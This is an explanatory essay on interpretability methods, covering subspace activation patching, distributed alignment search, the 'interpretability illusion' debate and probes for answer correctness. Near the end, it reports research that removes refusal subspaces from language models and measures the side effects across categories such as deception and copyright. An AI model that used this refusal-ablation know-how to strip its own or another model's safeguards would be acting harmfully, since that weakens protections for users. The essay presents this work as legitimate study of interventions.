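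Even a well-defined angle can arise by chance. Unrelated subspaces are nearly perpendicular by default, so a nearly perpendicular angle is weak evidence that two concepts are separate. High overlap is better evidence of a shared mechanism, but only if it exceeds the overlap between unrelated concepts fitted in the same way. The persona subspaces did not meet this standard, because the subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across subject areas. The shared subspace for arithmetic has stronger support, because swapping activations from one task into another produced the predicted sums.

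## Does acting on a subspace show more than acting on a direction?

Swapping activations between runs shows what a model does with a subspace, which angles alone cannot show. But a larger subspace gives researchers more ways to get the result they expect. Choosing one direction in a 768-dimensional activation space involves 767 degrees of freedom, whereas choosing a 256-dimensional subspace involves 131,072. If editing the subspace changes the output as predicted and editing the best direction does not, the extra dimensions may hold part of the variable, or they may only have made a fit easier to find.

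### Swapping part of an activation

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input but replace one of its activations with the value from another input. Subspace patching replaces only the activation's component in a chosen subspace. If P is the orthogonal projector onto the subspace, the activation y from the first input becomes y + P(y′ − y), where y′ is the activation from the second input. The component perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change.

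Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from a guess about the algorithm that a network implements and proceed as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, such as whether two inputs are equal, and a number of dimensions k.
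2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record one layer's activation in each run.
3. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R, replace k of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotate back.
4. Continue the base run from the edited activation. Compare the output with what the algorithm would return if its variable had the source's value.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent until the two agree as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

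The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted output, called interchange intervention accuracy.

A two-neuron network for "x₁ and x₂" shows why the rotation matters. Its neurons compute h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° and h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°, and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing the base's x₁ with the source's should make the answer true. Replacing the first neuron's value instead turns (−0.34, 0.94) into (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the answer is still false. If we first undo the 20° rotation, the coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

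Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, in the sense that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. They compared three guesses about what its first layer of 16 neurons stores:

| Guess | 1 dimension per variable | 2 dimensions | 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 85% | 85% | 90% |
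| Which object comes first | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Random guessing scores about 50%. Adding dimensions raised the scores of hypotheses that were already doing well but not the score of the hypothesis about the first object, so the extra capacity to fit the data cannot be the whole explanation. However, these scores are on the training data, and each is the best of three runs.

Another of their experiments shows that swapping a large subspace can give misleading results. In a fine-tuned BERT language model, swapping 256 dimensions seemed to transfer whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "vehicle", with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split this subspace into parts that identified the two words, with up to 98% accuracy, so the subspace stored the words' identities rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, so that network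 does seem to store whether the first pair is equal.

Researchers also have to choose k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each k, keeps the best and scores it on held-out swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k along with the rotation.

### A swap that works through an unused direction

A swap can produce exactly the predicted output without changing the part of the network that normally computes that output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a minimal example with one input x and three hidden neurons. The input weights are (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

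The third neuron carries the signal. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Now swap from x = 5 into x = 1 along the unit vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons:

- The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their projections onto v differ by 4/√2.
- Adding 4/√2 times v to the first activation gives (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).
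- The output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, exactly what a successful swap should give.

Swapping either of these neurons alone leaves the output at 1. The combination changes the output because the first neuron supplies the difference between the inputs and the second carries it to the output. No input produces the activation (3, 2, 1).

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT2-small. When a sentence about Mary and John visiting a shop stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads, which use it to copy the other name. The neurons of layer 8 lie between these two groups of heads and seem to contribute almost nothing. DAS still found a direction among these neurons that appeared to control the information about the name's position.

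The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the log-odds favor the wrong name on average.

| What was swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
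| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping all the neurons of layer 8 made the model slightly more confident in the right name. If those neurons stored the position, the swap should have transferred it instead. Most of the effect of the direction in layer 8 also depended on a component that the layer's output weights map to zero. These weights map 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. The direction in the residual stream did well in all three versions of the test. Swaps there are safer because all later computation at that token has to pass through it.

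Two common precautions, testing on held-out data and using more dimensions, did not prevent the problem. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, and the misleading direction still passed. The effect was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about distributed representations. They argue that the third neuron in the small example would also fail the test above. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights cancel, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect the output. Swapping along the second part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, keeping only 20% of the effect.

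The arithmetic is right, but the example is too small to settle the question. By the same calculation, the supposedly misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it does better than the third neuron. If we first scale the remaining parts to length 1, both directions keep 100%, because the network's single output number depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the readable part of any vector lies along that line. Scaling therefore removes the objection, although according to a footnote in the reply it would strengthen it. GPT2-small's layer has 768 readable dimensions, and the test did separate the two directions there.

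The reply makes a stronger point about what "unused" means. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the hidden coordinates of the small network so that v becomes an axis, that axis carries the whole signal and the other two appear unused. The network computes the same function under either description, so its function gives no reason to prefer the original. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. In a real transformer, however, the same rotation would have to mix the neurons of one layer with the residual stream that bypasses them.

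Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT2-small weak. The direction changed at most 4.2% of answers, although the model solves 91.6% of the problems and DAS has reached about 85% in other work. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that halves the log-odds is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

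Neither argument explains away the result for the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. A random layer has not learned to store anything, so the effect does not require two learned representations of the position that normally cancel. Their swap shows that one can change the answer through these neurons, but not that the model normally uses them for this.

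### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, but the theory behind it allows other maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable, invertible function in place of the rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without further restrictions on the map, and under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm. A perfect score is then no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

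The two-neuron network shows how this can happen. One can also compute "x₁ and x₂" by first checking whether the inputs are equal and then returning "equal and x₂". The network never checks for equality, since it only rotates its inputs and adds them up. But suppose we use a lookup table that relabels its four activations:

| Input | Label "equal" | Label "x₂" | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
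| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | false |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | true |

If we take (0, 1) as the base and swap in the "equal" label from (0, 0), the labels become (1, 1). The table converts them to the activation for (1, 1), and the network answers "true", as the equality algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, because each pair of labels belongs to exactly one activation. The match with the algorithm therefore comes from the table, although we were crediting it to the network.

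Restricting the map to linear subspaces prevents this. On the input (0, 1), the two-neuron network is 1.20 short of its threshold, but swapping with (0, 0) along any single direction adds at most 0.41. Swapping both dimensions gives (0, 0), for which the answer is false, so no linear subspace makes the network appear to check for equality. The failed guess about the first object in Geiger and colleagues' experiment shows that a wrong hypothesis about a trained network can also be rejected using linear maps.

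Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't rule out misleading results, since the misleading direction in GPT2-small was linear. Linear maps also become more flexible in large spaces. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on an untrained network that performed at chance, DAS could not improve the score with a small hidden layer, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A linear search will also miss a variable that the network stores in a curved way that no flat subspace isolates. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of maps a dilemma because, once we allow nonlinear maps, we have no principle for deciding how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Linearity avoids the dilemma only if we already have reason to believe that the network represents the variable linearly.

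### How many dimensions does correctness need?

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that language models represent whether an answer is correct in a subspace of two to eight dimensions. They gave 11 models questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers, and recorded the activation at the end of each answer. They then used partial least squares to find the directions along which the activations vary most closely with correctness. For each number of directions, they trained a linear probe and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one.

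In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC rose from 0.895 with one direction to 0.931 with two, then fell to 0.890 with 32. The other models peaked at between two and eight directions. But a linear probe inside a subspace still combines the subspace's coordinates into one weighted sum, which is a projection onto a single direction of the full activation space. The extra dimensions help the method find a better direction from a limited number of labels, but they don't show that correctness has several dimensions.

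The study's other main result also suggests that one direction is enough. Inside the subspace, comparing an activation's distances to the averages for correct and incorrect answers performed within 0.02 of a trained probe. The points equally far from two averages form a flat boundary, so an activation's position along the line through the averages determines which side it is on. Using two or three averages for each class made the results worse.

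Interventions do not change this picture. Moving Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction changed its error rate by 9.1 percentage points from one extreme to the other, while random directions had almost no effect. Erasing one direction reduced detection to chance in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues accept that neither result limits the number of dimensions, and they rely on DAS for that:

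| Model | AUC with 1 dimension | Best AUC | AUC with 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5 dimensions) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

They conclude that the causal effect fits into at most five dimensions. But one dimension scores within about 0.01 of the best in every model, so the table supports "one" nearly as well as "at most five". Their version of DAS also can't show how many dimensions the model uses, because it worked on stored activations and tried to change a classifier's prediction, not the model's answer.

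The best argument in this study for more dimensions is that a probe trained on the misconception questions scored only 0.39–0.66 on three other sets of questions. Correctness may therefore lie along different directions for different tasks. But training on several datasets together raised the score on an unseen dataset to 0.73–0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models tested, so a single better-chosen direction may be enough there too.

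### Does overlap predict side effects?

If two behaviours share part of a subspace, we might expect editing one to change the other. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested this on refusals in five categories, including copyright, sexual content and deception. For each category, they compared the model's activations when it was told to comply and when it was told to refuse, and used the two main directions of variation as the category's subspace. They then removed one category's subspace from the activations and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed in the other categories.

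Before calculating the projector overlap, they removed two directions associated with the decision to refuse, which would otherwise make all categories look alike. The remaining overlap predicted the size of the side effects only weakly:

| Model | Correlation with size of side effect | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.43 | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.16 | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 5% |

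Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had correlations of about 0.35 and 0.21, while Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern. The results also depend on how many decision directions the researchers removed before measuring overlap. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.54 when they removed one and 0.02 when they removed four. The interventions always removed the original subspaces, including the decision directions, so the researchers measured overlap on different subspaces from the ones they intervened on.

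Removing the subspace for deception often affected another category much more than removing that category's subspace affected deception. Projector overlap cannot explain this difference, because it is the same whichever subspace is removed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a subspace has larger side effects if it also lies close to the decision directions. Their results for the smaller models mostly fit this, but for larger models they also describe the opposite pattern, with larger effects at larger angles.

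They consider a single direction insufficient for these behaviours, based on a comparison in one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

| Dimensions removed | Effect on the same category | Average effect on the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

The second dimension doubled the effect on the intended category but tripled the effect on the others, and the third added only side effects. The single direction was therefore the best of the three for changing one behaviour and leaving the rest alone. Removing only a fraction of a two-dimensional subspace did not help, because the intended effect shrank along with the side effects. Random planes had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than the learned subspaces, so the learned subspaces clearly affect the model's behaviour, but this control does not show that they need two dimensions.

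### A fair test

A convincing case for a subspace needs a comparison in which extra room cannot explain the result:

1. **Match the size.** A k-dimensional subspace should compete with the best single direction and with k separately found directions edited together. The researchers should also fit a k-dimensional subspace to a wrong algorithm, which has exactly as many free parameters.
2. **Hold out values as well as sentences.** The misleading direction in GPT2-small worked with new names and templates. A harder test is whether a subspace fitted to some values of a variable also transfers values that it has never seen.
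3. **Use realistic controls.** Random subspaces should come from the directions in which activations actually vary. Repeating the search in a network with random weights shows how much a search can find where there is nothing to find.
4. **Check the route.** Swapping the whole layer should also transfer the variable, and the effect should survive when the researchers keep only the part that later layers read.
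5. **Predict something that the best direction gets wrong.** The researchers should state this prediction before fitting the subspace.

Suppose that a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle and reads the day from the position. Swapping two days' components in the plane of the circle would exchange their positions exactly, whichever two days are chosen. Swapping their components along a single direction would do so only if the line between the two days is parallel to that direction. The lines between the 21 pairs of days have seven different directions, with three pairs for each, so a single direction can exchange at most three pairs exactly.

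Seven separate directions, one for each day, could still reproduce all 21 exchanges, as they could in the experiments of Engels and colleagues. To rule out this possibility, one could run DAS using only Monday to Friday and then test swaps involving Saturday and Sunday. If all seven days share a plane, five days are more than enough to find it, and the weekend swaps should work without refitting. If each day has its own perpendicular direction, nothing about fitting a subspace to the weekdays would make it include the Saturday and Sunday directions, and the swaps should fail.
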